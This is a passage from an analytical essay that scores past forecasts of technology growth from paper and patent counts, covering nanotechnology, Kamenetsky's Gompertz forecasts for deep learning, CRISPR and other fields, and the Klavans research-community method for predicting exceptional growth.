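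Schmoch and Thielmann attributed the continued growth in papers to public funding. They predicted that any dip in patents would be shorter and shallower than usual, because public support and market demand would help remove the technical obstacles sooner. They expected a second period of steep growth to follow.

Later paper counts support the first half of this. Wang, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Updating a Search Strategy to Track Emerging Nanotechnologies*, counted 98,427 papers for 2007, 149,950 for 2012 and 216,459 for 2017. The count grew by 8.8% a year in the first five years and 7.6% a year in the next five. Applying Schmoch and Thielmann's recent growth rate of 9% to the 2012 count overestimates the 2017 count by 7%, while applying Roco's ten-year average of 16% overestimates it by 45%. A second steep rise had not appeared by 2017.

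The prediction about patents is harder to score because it didn't specify how deep or long the pause would be, so almost any later data could fit it. Patenting did not collapse. StatNano's *Beyond the Numbers* reports more than 1.078 million nanotechnology patents granted worldwide from 2000 to 2025, an average of about 41,000 a year. But a 26-year total can't show whether patenting dipped around 2010.

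### A logistic forecast with a delay

Kamenetsky's curve and the ordinary logistic both assume that a field responds immediately to its own size. *Introducing time delay in the evolution of new technology* (2013) applied the logistic curve to investment in nanotechnology and the number of articles about it, then added a delay of the kind ecologists use for animal populations.

In the standard delayed version, the field grows at a rate of r·P(t)·(1 − P(t−τ)/K), where τ is the delay in years and K is the ceiling on output, so growth depends on how full the field was τ years ago. Some delay is plausible in research, because a student who chooses a field today may not publish in it for several years. The field may be crowded by then, but the papers still appear, so output can overshoot the ceiling and fall back.

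Overshooting begins when r·τ, the growth rate times the delay, exceeds about 0.37, and the swings never die out if it exceeds about 1.57. Growth of 16% a year corresponds to an r of 0.15, so a delay of two and a half years would be enough for an overshoot, while permanent cycles would need a delay of more than ten years. Slow reactions could therefore produce a rise, a dip and a second rise without any technical obstacle of the kind that Schmoch and Thielmann had in mind.

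So far, worldwide paper counts have not fallen. Wang and colleagues concluded that the number of papers was still growing roughly in a straight line up to 2017, with no sign of the levelling off expected in a logistic (S-shaped) curve. That doesn't rule out a logistic curve, because the middle of one is also nearly straight.

Exactly one logistic curve passes through the paper's counts for 2007, 2012 and 2017, with a ceiling of about 586,000 papers a year. But the paper reports that indexing for 2017 was incomplete. If the final 2017 count were 3% higher, the ceiling would roughly double, to about 1.19 million. A curve fitted to every year's count would be less sensitive to an error in one year than a curve fitted to three points.

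### Three patent searches and nine search modules

Nanotechnology has no agreed boundary, so Schmoch and Thielmann searched for patents in three ways. The official patent class B82, which covers core nanoscale techniques, produced the fewest patents. The European Patent Office's separate code, Y01N, also covered specific applications and produced many more. The third search used about 40 linked keyword commands and included inventions in which nanotechnology was only one element.

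The Y01N and keyword counts were similar until about 2001. The keyword count then became higher and kept rising until 2008, while the Y01N count began to fall after 2005. An analyst using Y01N would have dated the end of the boom three years earlier. Schmoch and Thielmann used the keyword search for their main results, so their description of a slight recent dip depends on that choice.

Roco's figures for the same decade show patent applications growing 33% a year, from 1,197 in 2000 to about 20,000 in 2010. Differences in coverage may explain much of the conflict with Schmoch and Thielmann's figures. Roco used worldwide totals, whereas Schmoch and Thielmann counted only applications to the European Patent Office or through the international patent system, which leaves out inventions that companies sought to protect only in their home countries.

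Searches for papers vary just as much. Wang and colleagues built theirs from nine modules. The first finds any word beginning with "nano" and returned 1.5 million of the 2.3 million records for 1991 to 2017. Others cover quantum dots, self-assembly, certain kinds of microscopy or materials such as graphene, and two collect papers from specialist journals. Some terms count only if a word such as "film" or "polymer" also appears. A cleaning step then removes false matches, including papers about the film *Nanook of the North*.

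The researchers judged which terms to include by reading a sample of about 20 records for each candidate and estimating how many were really about nanotechnology. One of them, a specialist in tracking the field rather than a nanotechnology researcher, did most of this reading. They left out "atomic layer deposition", a way of building up very thin films, because only 2 of the 20 papers in its sample seemed relevant. StatNano includes that term, along with quantum computing.

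Wang and colleagues' count for 2017 is about 40% higher than StatNano's. They included conference papers and books, which StatNano excludes, but this difference explains only part of the gap. Their growth rate also implies about 127,000 papers in 2010, compared with Roco's 78,842.

The gaps between such counts also change over time. Papers in Web of Science's category for nanoscience journals rose from 28,346 in 2007 to 45,906 in 2017, or 4.9% a year, compared with 8.2% for the full search. By the category count, nanotechnology grew no faster than science as a whole, even though the category expanded from 27 journals in 2005 to 92 in 2017.

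The number of papers outside the category grew by 9.3% a year. Wang and colleagues think nanotechnology was spreading into chemistry, energy research and medicine, which seems likely. But they acknowledge that other researchers now use the field's vocabulary in work that isn't about nanotechnology, and a keyword search cannot easily separate the two.

When Wang and colleagues updated the nanotechnology search, they added some 35 terms and variants, and treated strong recent growth in a term as a sign that it belonged. Terms chosen partly because they are rising will raise recent counts more than older ones, which makes the field appear to grow faster. Never updating the search makes growth appear slower, because the search misses papers on new materials. The additions were small, at less than 10% in each of the three modules for which the researchers give a figure.

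### Public money and the growth in papers

Wang and colleagues had expected that papers might decline along with US funding. Support for most of the American nanotechnology centres had ended, and the government's request for 2019 was $1.4 billion, 5% less than the previous year's estimated budget. Even so, the number of papers with American authors rose by 59% between 2007 and 2017, about half the worldwide increase. That number has since stopped growing. StatNano counted 24,425 American papers for 2020 and 23,207 for 2025.

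The world total kept rising because other countries kept investing, as the National Academies' *A Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2020) describes. China's share of nanotechnology papers grew from 39% in 2018 to 46% in 2024. Its output rose by about 80% over those six years, while the combined output of all other countries rose by about 37%, so China supplied well over half of the increase.

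Output grew even faster in some smaller countries. In Wang and colleagues' data, Saudi Arabia went from 58 papers in 2007 to 3,496 in 2017. By 2024, nearly a fifth of all Saudi and Iranian papers were on nanotechnology, which StatNano takes as a sign of a special national focus.

These patterns fit the view of Talebian, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *Facts and figures on materials science and nanotechnology progress and investment*, that the field's growth depends heavily on government funding. They don't prove it, because several of the same countries were expanding all of their research at the time. Changes in funding also take years to affect the publication count, since already funded projects keep producing papers after a cut.

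If government funding drove the growth in nanotechnology papers, then forecasting the number of papers largely meant forecasting government budgets, and after about 2010 China's in particular. An analyst could not have predicted China's spending from the yearly counts up to 2000. Schmoch and Thielmann asked whether the research would stop if public support ended.

### The trillion-dollar market

The most ambitious forecasts concerned sales. In 2001 Roco and a co-author published an estimate that products incorporating nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion a year by 2015. Roco repeated the estimate in a 2012 presentation, where he also extrapolated sales to $3 trillion by 2020 and made a similar extrapolation for the workforce. Both sales figures follow from growth of about 25% a year, starting from roughly $30 billion in 2000.

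For a decade the market seemed to be on course. Roco (2011), in *The long view of nanotechnology development*, put it at about $250 billion in 2009 and estimated $300 billion for 2010. The number of papers was also growing quickly, which looked like supporting evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* noted that data on revenues and market share were not broadly available, and suggested that papers and patents might be early indicators of future competitiveness.

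Later estimates are much lower than the forecasts. China Daily reported in 2025 that a Chinese white paper projected a world market of $1.5 trillion by the end of that year, after growth of more than 17% a year since 2018. Growth of 17% a year implies a market of about $500 billion in 2018 and $680 billion in 2020. By these estimates, the market in 2018 was still half the size forecast for 2015, and the forecast for 2020 was more than four times too high.

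That comparison is rough, because there is no official measure of the market and private estimates use different definitions. Schmoch and Thielmann cite a breakdown in which basic nanomaterials are worth only 0.5% as much as the finished products that contain nanotechnology, and intermediate components about 20% as much. If the finished products were worth $1 trillion, the materials would be worth $5 billion and the components $200 billion. Most of the trillion would be the value of the other parts of products such as cars and phones. Market estimates for 2015 ranged from the low hundreds of billions of dollars to nearly $3 trillion, or about 15% of the world's production of goods.

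Even a perfect forecast of the number of papers would have been little help in judging which estimate was right. In Roco's figures, the number of papers rose 4.4-fold between 2000 and 2010 while the market grew tenfold, so the relationship between them was already changing while both were growing quickly. Papers depend mainly on research budgets. Sales also require a way to manufacture materials cheaply in bulk, evidence that they are safe, and customers who prefer them to existing products. Schmoch and Thielmann listed all of these as unsolved problems in 2012. They also found that papers in chemistry-related nanotechnology were still increasing rapidly, while patent applications had been falling for two years.

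## Deep learning, CRISPR and twenty other technologies forecast in 2019

Kamenetsky forecast the growth of 22 technologies using the Gompertz method, which he had backtested on 19 established ones. He expected rapid growth for CRISPR and deep learning, which is the training of neural networks with many layers. He expected ten others to grow gradually and six to decline: quantum computing, virtual reality, OLED displays, optical computing, nanodots and virotherapy (the use of viruses to treat disease). Biofuels would grow until 2020 and then decline. Bioplastics, nanomedicine and metal foam would stay level until 2025 or 2030 before any growth began.

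The report came out in 2019, but its counts appear to end in 2016, so a reader could have checked the first two years of each forecast on the day of publication.

### One hundred curves of the same shape

Kamenetsky wrote that a sudden breakthrough would raise a technology's publication count and a better rival would lower it. To allow for such surprises in his forecasts, he multiplied every yearly count by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5 and fitted a Gompertz curve to the altered counts. He did this 100 times for each technology, drew all 100 curves on one chart, and treated the places where they bunched together as the most likely futures. A second chart showed the average curve with a band of one standard deviation on either side.

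His worked example was cloaking, the use of special materials to hide objects from light or radar. Most of the forecast curves peaked around 2020 and then fell for 20 to 30 years.

This procedure measures how much the fitted curve depends on any single year's count. If small changes to a few early counts move the curve a lot, the 100 curves spread widely, and the analyst learns that the data are too thin. The spread has little to do with breakthroughs, which happen after the last data point and raise all the later counts together. The random numbers change only the past counts, and each year's change is independent of the next, so over a long series the changes largely cancel out.

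The band also leaves out the risk that the Gompertz curve is the wrong shape. All 100 curves follow the same formula, so none of them can show a second wave of growth. If a technology is about to have one, the curves will agree closely but all be wrong, and the narrow band will make the forecast look more certain than it is.

Kamenetsky also did not check how often the outcome falls inside such a band. For the nineteen established technologies, he evaluated only single curves. He seems to have chosen the range of 0.5 to 1.5 by judgement too, since he gives no derivation for it.

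### Deep learning and CRISPR before and after the forecast

Kamenetsky used Scopus, which has a consistent series of publication counts for each of his two rapidly growing technologies. Gupta and Dhawan (2019), in *Deep Learning Research*, counted papers from 2004 to 2017 with "deep learning" in the title or keywords. Dandoti and Ansari (2023), in *Global Research Assessment of CRISPR*, counted documents with "CRISPR" in the title, using data they downloaded in January 2021.

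| Year | Deep learning (title or keywords) | CRISPR (title) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 19 | 4 |
| 2008 | 34 | 9 |
| 2011 | 76 | 47 |
| 2012 | 115 | 68 |
| 2013 | 190 | 181 |
| 2014 | 382 | 344 |
| 2015 | 886 | 654 |
| 2016 | 2,137 | 1,015 |
| 2017 | 6,040 | 1,311 |
| 2018 | – | 1,558 |
| 2019 | – | 1,890 |
| 2020 | – | 2,150 |

Deep learning and CRISPR both grew rapidly after 2016, so both predictions were right. But only CRISPR's history looks like the curve that Kamenetsky fitted.

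In a Gompertz curve, the growth rate falls every year. Deep learning's growth rate rose every year, from 51% in 2012 to 141% in 2016 and 183% in 2017, so no Gompertz curve can reproduce it. This mismatch was already visible in the data up to 2016. The prediction of rapid growth was correct, but its success owed little to the formula.

CRISPR's publication count grew 90% in both 2014 and 2015, 55% in 2016, 29% in 2017, and between 14% and 21% a year from 2018 to 2020. It roughly doubled from 2016 to 2020, growing by an average of 21% a year. That is about four times the growth rate of science as a whole, so "rapid" seems fair, but its fastest percentage growth came before the forecast was published.

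The Gompertz assumption would have helped with CRISPR, whose growth rate had been falling since 2013. An analyst in 2016 who assumed the rate would keep falling by the same fraction each year would have forecast about 2,840 documents for 2020, 32% too many. Repeating the 2016 count would have given a forecast 53% too low, and continuing 2016's growth of 55% would have given about 5,900, nearly three times the actual count. The Gompertz forecast here is a reconstruction from five yearly counts (2012 to 2016), and Kamenetsky's own fit may have differed. He published his curves only as charts, without yearly numbers, so nobody can score them this way directly.

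Published average growth rates tend to hide slowdowns like CRISPR's. *CRISPR Technology* reports that the number of journal articles on CRISPR and its medical uses grew by an average of 50% a year from 2014 to 2023, based on the CAS Content Collection, a database of scientific literature and patents. In the Scopus series, growth had dropped well below 50% by 2017.

An average of yearly percentages can also exaggerate growth when the early counts are tiny. Gupta and Dhawan give deep learning's average growth as 107% a year, but that includes the jump from 3 papers in 2004 to 19 in 2005. A constant rate of about 80% a year would take the count from 3 to 6,040.

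### When the labels began to change

The deep learning series stops in 2017, when the field was still accelerating. For later years, *Deep Learning Formal Models*, by Boukhari, Choutri and colleagues, gives a narrower Scopus count of English-language journal papers that mention both deep learning and deep neural networks. The paper is about formally verifying such networks, but its search also returned papers that merely mentioned "performance", so the count is a fairly broad sample of the field.

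Their count rose from 231 in 2017 to 2,643 in 2021, an average of 84% a year. It then rose only 11% a year, to 3,283 in 2023, and they estimated 3,125 for 2024. They take this as a sign that the field is maturing. The 2024 estimate is weak evidence because they presented the work that December, before the count was complete, but the slowdown after 2021 is much clearer.

But some of it may be a change in vocabulary. Large language models are deep neural networks, but papers by their developers seldom need to mention this. *LLLMs* (2025) reports that by late 2024, large language models were the subject of three quarters of the papers at ACL, the language-processing conference, and over 30% of the papers in the study's arXiv sample. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data from five AI conferences, "large language models" overtook "reinforcement learning" as the most common topic label in 2024 and reached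 about 1,296 papers in 2025.

Khanbayov and Kurban found that the older label, "deep learning", kept growing steadily at those conferences. Still, anyone who counts only papers with that label will increasingly miss work that uses deep learning. A forecast that the label would level off would have been partly right, even though the research itself did not level off.

The new labels seem to cover too few papers to explain CRISPR's slowdown up to 2020. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Determination of factors driving the genome editing field in the CRISPR era* that base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, was growing by 2020. They judged that the field as a whole might not yet have matured.

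Prime editing, a related method that can also insert and delete short stretches of DNA, dates from 2019. The review *Prime Editing for Precision Genetic Medicine* included 5 studies from 2020, 44 from 2022 and 74 from 2025. A systematic review leaves out many papers, but the actual number of prime editing papers from 2020 would have to be many times larger than 5 to noticeably change a count above 2,000.

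Narrower CRISPR topics have moved in different directions. *The Use of CRISPR-Cas Systems for Viral Detection* counted 5 papers on that subject in 2019, 68 in 2021 and 53 in 2023. The timing suggests that the COVID-19 pandemic caused the jump, which nobody could have predicted from publication counts up to 2016. *The evolving landscape of gene editing therapies for human genetic diseases* found that 77% of the papers on gene-editing therapies for inherited diseases from 2005 to 2025 appeared in the last six years of that period.

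Publication counts for CRISPR as a whole after 2020 come from different searches, so they can't be compared directly with the Scopus series. Halmi, Zulkifli and Kamarul Zaman (2023), in *CRISPR-Cas9 Genome Editing*, found 2,249 papers in Web of Science for 2022, the highest yearly count in their data.

Jiang, Gulín-González and Chen (2026), in *Scientometric Analysis of the Combined Application of Molecular Docking Technique and CRISPR*, counted papers that mention CRISPR or related terms together with drugs or computer models of how molecules bind. The count rose from 69 in 2015 to 825 in 2022, fell to 761 in 2023 and rose to 871 in 2024. Growth has averaged less than 3% a year since 2022, which suggests that the rapid growth has ended, at least in medicine.

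### Forecasting both fields from 2011

Deep learning and CRISPR both had their breakthroughs in 2012. A deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and biochemists showed that the CRISPR protein Cas9 could cut DNA at a site of their choosing. Scopus has enough earlier papers on each field to show what an analyst would have forecast at the start of 2012.

The number of deep learning papers rose fourfold in six years, from 19 in 2005 to 76 in 2011. Another fourfold rise would have given 304 papers in 2017, but there were 6,040, about twenty times as many. Measuring past growth from 2004, when there were 3 papers, gives a faster rate and raises the forecast to about 1,200, still only a fifth of the actual number.

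Kamenetsky's random multiplications could not have produced the actual count for 2017 with an exponential curve fitted to all seven counts from 2005 to 2011. Without them, the curve gives about 346 papers. Multiplying the counts by random numbers between 0.5 and 1.5 and refitting the curve each time gives a one-standard-deviation band of roughly 190 to 570. Even the most favourable random numbers possible, which halve the early counts and raise the late ones by half, give only about 2,700.

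Of the 201 "deep learning" papers that Gupta and Dhawan found for 2004 to 2010, Scopus classed 122 under social sciences and 97 under computer science, with some in both. Most of the 122 were probably about education, where the term means understanding a subject instead of memorising it. An analyst extrapolating the total would have been forecasting education research as much as neural network research.

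The number of CRISPR documents grew from 4 in 2005 to 47 in 2011, or 51% a year. Continuing at that rate gives 243 documents for 2015 and 552 for 2017, but the actual counts were 654 and 1,311. For 2020 it gives 1,893, only 12% below the actual 2,150. The forecast missed the surge but came close in 2020 because the field's growth had slowed by then.

That forecast was close only by luck. An analyst who measured growth from 2008 instead of 2005 would have found a rate of 73% a year. This rate gives about 1,280 documents for 2017, which is almost exactly right, and about 6,700 for 2020, which is three times the actual number. The analyst could not have used the data to 2011 to choose between the starting years, because both counts were small, with four documents in 2005 and nine in 2008.

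Even the accurate versions would not have predicted gene editing. Huang and colleagues describe CRISPR before 2012 as a niche topic in microbiology, about how bacteria defend themselves against viruses. Extrapolating from those papers would have forecast only continued interest among microbiologists. A university hiring on that basis would have looked for bacteriologists, but most of the later demand came from people working on human cells, mice and disease.

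The breakthrough also upset forecasts for rival technologies. Researchers could already edit genes with zinc-finger nucleases, TALENs and meganucleases. Huang and colleagues found that CRISPR papers overtook papers on these older tools in 2013, within months of the first demonstration in human cells. By 2020 CRISPR papers outnumbered the others more than ten to one, and papers on the older tools had been declining since CRISPR editing arrived. An analyst who had extended a rising trend for TALENs in 2011 would have been wrong because of CRISPR, which was then a microbiology topic with 47 papers that year.

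### The predicted declines

Forecasts of growth are more likely to come true because scientific output as a whole is growing. At the rates NCSES measured in Scopus, the world's output rose by about 50% between 2016 and 2024, so a technology could lose nearly a third of its share of publications over those years without its paper count falling. Kamenetsky's six predictions of decline were therefore the riskiest on his list and would deserve the most credit if they came true.

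The decline he predicted for quantum computing almost certainly did not happen. *Quantum Machine Learning* (2025), which covers research combining quantum computing with machine learning, found 9,493 papers from 2000 to 2023. There were nearly eighteen times as many in 2023 as in 2015, which is growth of about 43% a year. If growth after 2015 was steady, these figures imply about 140 papers in 2015 and roughly 2,500 in 2023.

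Quantum machine learning is only one branch of quantum computing, so the comparison is indirect. For the whole field to have declined, its other branches would have had to lose more papers each year than quantum machine learning gained, while governments and large companies were investing heavily in quantum hardware.

The error probably arose because the curve cannot represent a second rise, a weakness Kamenetsky's backtest had already revealed. The virtual reality forecast could have gone wrong in the same way. Oculus and HTC began selling consumer headsets in 2016, the last year of his data, and cheap equipment can start a second wave of research. That is a reason to doubt the predicted decline, but only a count of papers could show whether it happened. It is harder to guess whether OLED papers rose or fell. Researchers often publish less on the basic physics of a display once manufacturers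 have mastered it, so papers could have fallen while sales rose.

The table scores the predictions with usable counts. The others are hard to check exactly because Kamenetsky names his technologies but does not give his search strings, and counts depend heavily on the search used. Dandoti and Ansari found 9,489 documents with "CRISPR" in the title, and 30,616 with a broader search whose results went back to 1946, long before anyone had described CRISPR.

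| Technology | Prediction | Evidence since | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | Rapid growth | 2,137 papers in 2016, 6,040 in 2017; a narrower count slowed after 2021 | Right |
| CRISPR | Rapid growth | 1,015 documents in 2016, 2,150 in 2020, with growth slowing | Right |
| Nanomaterials | Gradual growth | All nanotechnology papers: 154,000 in 2017, 260,026 in 2024 | Probably right |
| Quantum computing | Decline | Quantum machine learning papers up nearly 18-fold from 2015 to 2023 | Almost certainly wrong |
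| Virtual reality, OLED, optical computing, nanodots, virotherapy | Decline | No comparable count | Unscored |
| Biofuels | Growth to 2020, then decline | No comparable count | Unscored |
| Aerogel, augmented reality, biosensors, directed energy, energy harvesting, fusion power, graphene, small satellites, wireless energy | Gradual growth | No comparable count | Unscored |
| Bioplastics | Steady to 2025, then possible growth | No comparable count | Unscored |
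| Nanomedicine | Steady to 2025, then rapid growth | No comparable count; too early for the second part | Unscored |
| Metal foam | Steady to 2030, then possible growth | Too early | Unscored |

The verdict on nanomaterials is based on StatNano's count for all of nanotechnology. StatNano widened its search partway through, which may have inflated the rise, but the rise is so large that the field almost certainly grew.

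Three of the four scored predictions were right, but those four are not a random sample of the 22. Bibliometricians write more papers about booming technologies than about stalled ones, so publication counts are easiest to find where a forecast of growth was correct. Most of the unscored predictions of decline could be right or wrong without anyone having noted it.

Some of Kamenetsky's forecasts are worded in ways that would make them hard to score even with perfect data. A forecast of "possible growth" cannot turn out false. His forecasts for metal foam also conflict, since his summary lists it among the technologies that have passed their peak and will decline, while his table has it holding steady until 2030 and then possibly growing.

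The forecasts of a long level stretch followed by a rise also resemble the false booms that Glavackij and colleagues found when they fitted S-curves to flat early counts. The nanomedicine boom that Kamenetsky predicted for after 2025 could be false too.

### How much credit for predicting more growth

In each of the three years to the end of 2016, the number of deep learning papers more than doubled and the number of CRISPR papers grew by at least half. Anyone who assumed that fast-growing fields would keep growing could have made the same two predictions as Kamenetsky without a model. The direction of these predictions is therefore almost no evidence that his method works.

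Khanbayov and Kurban's test of emerging AI topics shows how safe it is to predict only that a field will grow. Most of the topics that their early-warning rule flagged in 2022 failed to triple by 2025, but the four failures they name still grew. Federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay on many separate devices, and causal inference each peaked at 2.5 times their 2022 counts. Contrastive learning reached 2.1 times its 2022 count, and offline reinforcement learning reached 1.6 times.

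The rule also missed topics that did triple. Papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, rose 4.4-fold, but the rule excluded the topic because it was not new enough. Growing fields tend to keep growing, which helps forecasters, but it is harder to predict how much they will grow and when growth will slow. If deep learning papers had kept growing at their 2017 rate for four more years, there would have been about 385,000 of them in 2021, more than a tenth of the world's scientific output. Anyone could have predicted that the growth rate would fall, so a useful forecast needed to include when.

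Other published forecasts for these fields are mostly as safe as Kamenetsky's. In 2023, Halmi and colleagues predicted that the number of papers on CRISPR-Cas9 would keep rising in the following years because it had been rising steadily, but they gave no figure. The closest later evidence is the count by Jiang and colleagues, which fell by 8% in 2023 but was 6% above its 2022 level by 2024. If the number of CRISPR-Cas9 papers changed similarly, the forecast was wrong for the first year and barely right over two years.

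Jiang and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to their own series and concluded that it suggests continued acceleration, at least in the near term, though they expect the field to stabilise eventually. The curve fits closely (R² = 0.965), but any quadratic of this kind keeps accelerating, so the predicted acceleration comes from the choice of formula. The curve gives about 850 papers for 2023 and 980 for 2024, each about 12% above the number they counted. (These values assume that the curve skips one early year, which makes its yearly values add up to their total of 5,165 papers.) Extended to 2025, it gives about 1,115 papers. To reach that number, the field would have to grow 28% in one year, after growing 6% over the previous two years.

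Khanbayov and Kurban made a riskier forecast. They suggested that the five conferences, which accepted 216 papers on reasoning in AI models in 2025, could accept 500 or more a year by 2026 or 2027. If the topic grew at the conferences' long-run rate of about 30% a year, it would have around 280 papers in 2026 and 365 in 2027. It could therefore grow rapidly, to 400 papers in 2027, and still fall short of the forecast.

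## Statistical forecasts across tens of thousands of topics

Analysts study deep learning and CRISPR because both fields grew enormously, which makes them poor evidence on whether anyone can forecast growth. Hundreds of other topics may have shown the same early signs, such as a growing presence in leading journals, and then stalled. A study of only famous fields leaves out these false alarms.

One way to avoid this is to apply a fixed rule to every topic in a database and count all the mistakes. These rules predict which of tens of thousands of topics will grow unusually fast over the next few years, whereas a growth curve predicts how many papers a single field will have.

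### The target set by FUSE

The usual target for such forecasts comes from FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition), a programme that ran from 2011 to 2017 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. IARPA wanted software to scan papers and patents in English and Chinese and warn analysts about emerging technologies two to five years ahead. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), one of whom was the programme's founding manager, report in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* that the main difficulty was deciding what would count as a good forecast.

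FUSE set a target of 33% precision and 50% recall. Precision is the proportion of positive forecasts that come true, and recall is the proportion of actual events that were forecast. If 100 topics take off and the software predicts 150, then 50 of its predictions must be right to meet the target, leaving 100 false alarms and 50 missed topics.

The critical success index combines the two into one number. It divides the hits by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses, so here it is 50/(50 + 100 + 50), or 25%. The index ignores the topics that the software correctly left off its list. This matters because exceptional growth is rare. If 4% of topics take off, a forecaster who always says "no" will be right 96% of the time but score zero on the index.

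In a preprint of their paper, Klavans and colleagues presented the target as the minimum that analysts would find useful. In the published version, they instead compare it with forecasts of major storms three days ahead, which are right about one time in three and miss about half of the storms. Neither explanation shows that a list with two false alarms for every hit is worth having, because that depends on how the list is used. A false alarm does much less harm to an analyst who spends an afternoon reading about the topic than to a university that founds an institute for it.

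### A map of about 100,000 research communities

Klavans and colleagues used an algorithm to divide tens of millions of Scopus papers into about 100,000 research communities, which are groups of papers that cite one another much more than they cite other papers. They took the idea of research communities from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, who thought that a typical one might have a hundred members working on a shared problem. Because the researchers did not choose topics by keyword, they could not select only those that later became famous.

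They made two maps. The older one sorted papers from 1996 to 2012 into 91,726 communities, and they later added papers up to 2017 to those same communities. The newer one, built in 2019, sorted papers up to 2018 into 104,677 communities.

They define exceptional growth as a rise of more than 8% a year in a community's publication share, measured from its highest level so far to three years after the forecast. They chose three years because publication delays make shorter forecasts unreliable and communities change too much beyond five years.

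The 8% threshold comes from business, where analysts traditionally use 10% revenue growth to pick out promising products. Klavans and colleagues estimate that the total number of publications grows by roughly 2% a year, so 8% growth in share means about 10% growth in papers.

The threshold for "exceptional" growth is therefore fairly low. Growth of 8% a year compounds to 26% over three years, and a community with 20 papers a year would need only about 27 three years later. CRISPR as a whole would have met this threshold between 2017 and 2020, after its boom had slowed.

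The researchers then tried ten indicators of a community's age, prestige and size. They added the indicators one at a time to a probit regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, and stopped at four, when adding another no longer helped much.

| Indicator | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Recency of papers | The average of 1/(age + 1) over the community's papers from the past ten years | 0.473 |
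| Stage | 1/(years since peak share + 1), which is 1 for a community at its peak now | 0.292 |
| Prestige | Number of papers this year in the 250 top journals | 0.113 |
| Change in references | Whether the papers now cite newer work than was usual for the community | 0.100 |

The score is a weighted sum of indicators, each measured in standard deviations above or below the average community. In 2014, for example, research on software-defined networks had values of 5.03 for recency, 3.47 for stage, 3.12 for prestige and 0.54 for change in references. Its score was 3.80, with almost two thirds coming from recency. This was the highest score in computing, and the community's share then grew 46% a year.

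Small (2005) had already suggested that a research area is more likely to grow rapidly if its highly cited papers are recent. Unlike recency, the size of a community added almost nothing once the other indicators were in the model.

### Results for the whole map and by field

To test the score, Klavans and colleagues ranked the communities by it and counted those at the top as forecasts of exceptional growth. They made 1.5 times as many forecasts as there were communities that grew exceptionally, the ratio in the FUSE target. A real forecaster would not know in advance how many communities would grow exceptionally. Knowing this probably gave them only a small advantage, since the proportion of communities that were large enough and grew exceptionally stayed fairly constant from year to year.

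When they included every community, the index was below 25% in every year on both maps. When they included only communities with at least 20 papers in the forecast year, the index was above 25% in every year on the newer map and in every year except 2010, 2011 and 2012 on the older map.

A community with five papers needs only seven to qualify, so many of the outcomes depend on chance, and the researchers' clients had no interest in such small topics. These are good reasons to leave out the small communities, but doing so means that the method meets its target only for topics that already have an established literature. Scopus had nine documents with "CRISPR" in the title in 2008, so the test would have excluded a community of that size.

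Results also differed by field. The table gives the forecasts made in 2014 on the older map for communities with at least 20 papers. The index and the bottom row are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Field | Communities | Grew exceptionally | Precision | Recall | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied physics | 2,451 | 139 | 46% | 68% | 38% |
| Computing | 3,261 | 172 | 43% | 65% | 35% |
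| Biochemistry | 2,685 | 98 | 42% | 62% | 34% |
| Medicine | 5,466 | 113 | 35% | 51% | 26% |
| Basic physics | 877 | 10 | 36% | 50% | 26% |
| Engineering | 2,907 | 163 | 34% | 50% | 25% |
| Infectious disease | 971 | 21 | 31% | 43% | 22% |
| Sustainability | 3,618 | 134 | 31% | 46% | 22% |
| Civics | 4,473 | 155 | 20% | 30% | 13% |
| All fields | 26,709 | 1,005 | 35% | 53% | 27% |

The method did best in fields whose papers are often cited in patents and worst in civics, which covers politics, law, economics and management. Klavans and colleagues suspect that early signs of growth in civics and sustainability appear in the news media and online before they appear in journals. The result for basic physics means little because, with only ten communities growing exceptionally, one more hit would have raised the index from 26% to 33%.

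Within computing, the discipline that covers computer vision and language processing had an index of 44%. Of its 522 communities, 43 grew exceptionally. The forecasts included 33 of those 43, along with 32 communities that did not grow exceptionally. AI was thus one of the easier subjects to forecast in 2014, at least as to which topics would gain share.

### How much comes from recent momentum

Klavans and colleagues report the figures needed to calculate how simpler methods would have scored in 2013. The older map then had 27,302 communities with at least 20 papers, of which 1,177 (4.3%) went on to grow exceptionally. Naming 1,766 communities at random (1.5 times 1,177) would have produced about 76 hits and an index of 2.7%.

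A community's stage alone does much better than chance. The last column below follows from the definition of exceptional growth.

| Years since peak share | Communities | Grew exceptionally | Rise above old peak needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,397 | 17.9% | 26% |
| 1 | 2,379 | 6.7% | 36% |
| 2 | 1,814 | 1.6% | 47% |
| 3 to 5 | 4,562 | 0.4% | 59–85% |
| More than 5 | 13,150 | 0.03% | at least 100% |

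A naive forecaster who picked every community at its peak share would have had 967 hits, 4,430 false alarms and 210 misses, which gives an index of 17%. This rule alone covers about two thirds of the distance from random picking to the FUSE target, and the rest of the model covers the remainder.

These counts also show that studying only successes would overstate how well a record share predicts exceptional growth. Although 82% of the communities that grew exceptionally were at a record share when the forecast was made, 82% of all communities at a record share did not grow exceptionally.

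The contrast between 17.9% and 0.03% exaggerates the effect of momentum, because the definition measures growth from a community's peak. A community at its peak qualifies if its share rises 26% in three years. One that peaked six years ago must regain its lost share and then double its old peak in the same three years, so even a strong revival would usually fail.

It is fairer to compare how often communities set a new record the following year. On the older map, 31% of communities at their peak in 2011 set a new record in 2012, compared with 3.9% of those more than five years past their peak. Momentum still matters a great deal by this measure, but the ratio is about eight to one instead of nearly 600 to one.

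The index also depends on how common the event is, so scores from different tests are not directly comparable. Khanbayov and Kurban's rule for spotting AI topics that would triple had 19 hits, 52 false alarms and 11 misses, for an index of 23%, compared with 27% for the map as a whole. Their rule beat chance by a much smaller factor than the map did, because more than an eighth of their topics tripled and naming the same number at random would have scored about 10%.

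### How the future leaks into a backtest

The communities can contain information about the future. When the algorithm places a 2010 paper on a map built in 2019, it uses both the papers it cites and the later papers that cite it. For 2010 papers, the 2019 map used 69 million references and 39 million later citations, so more than a third of the links came from papers that an analyst in 2010 could not have seen.

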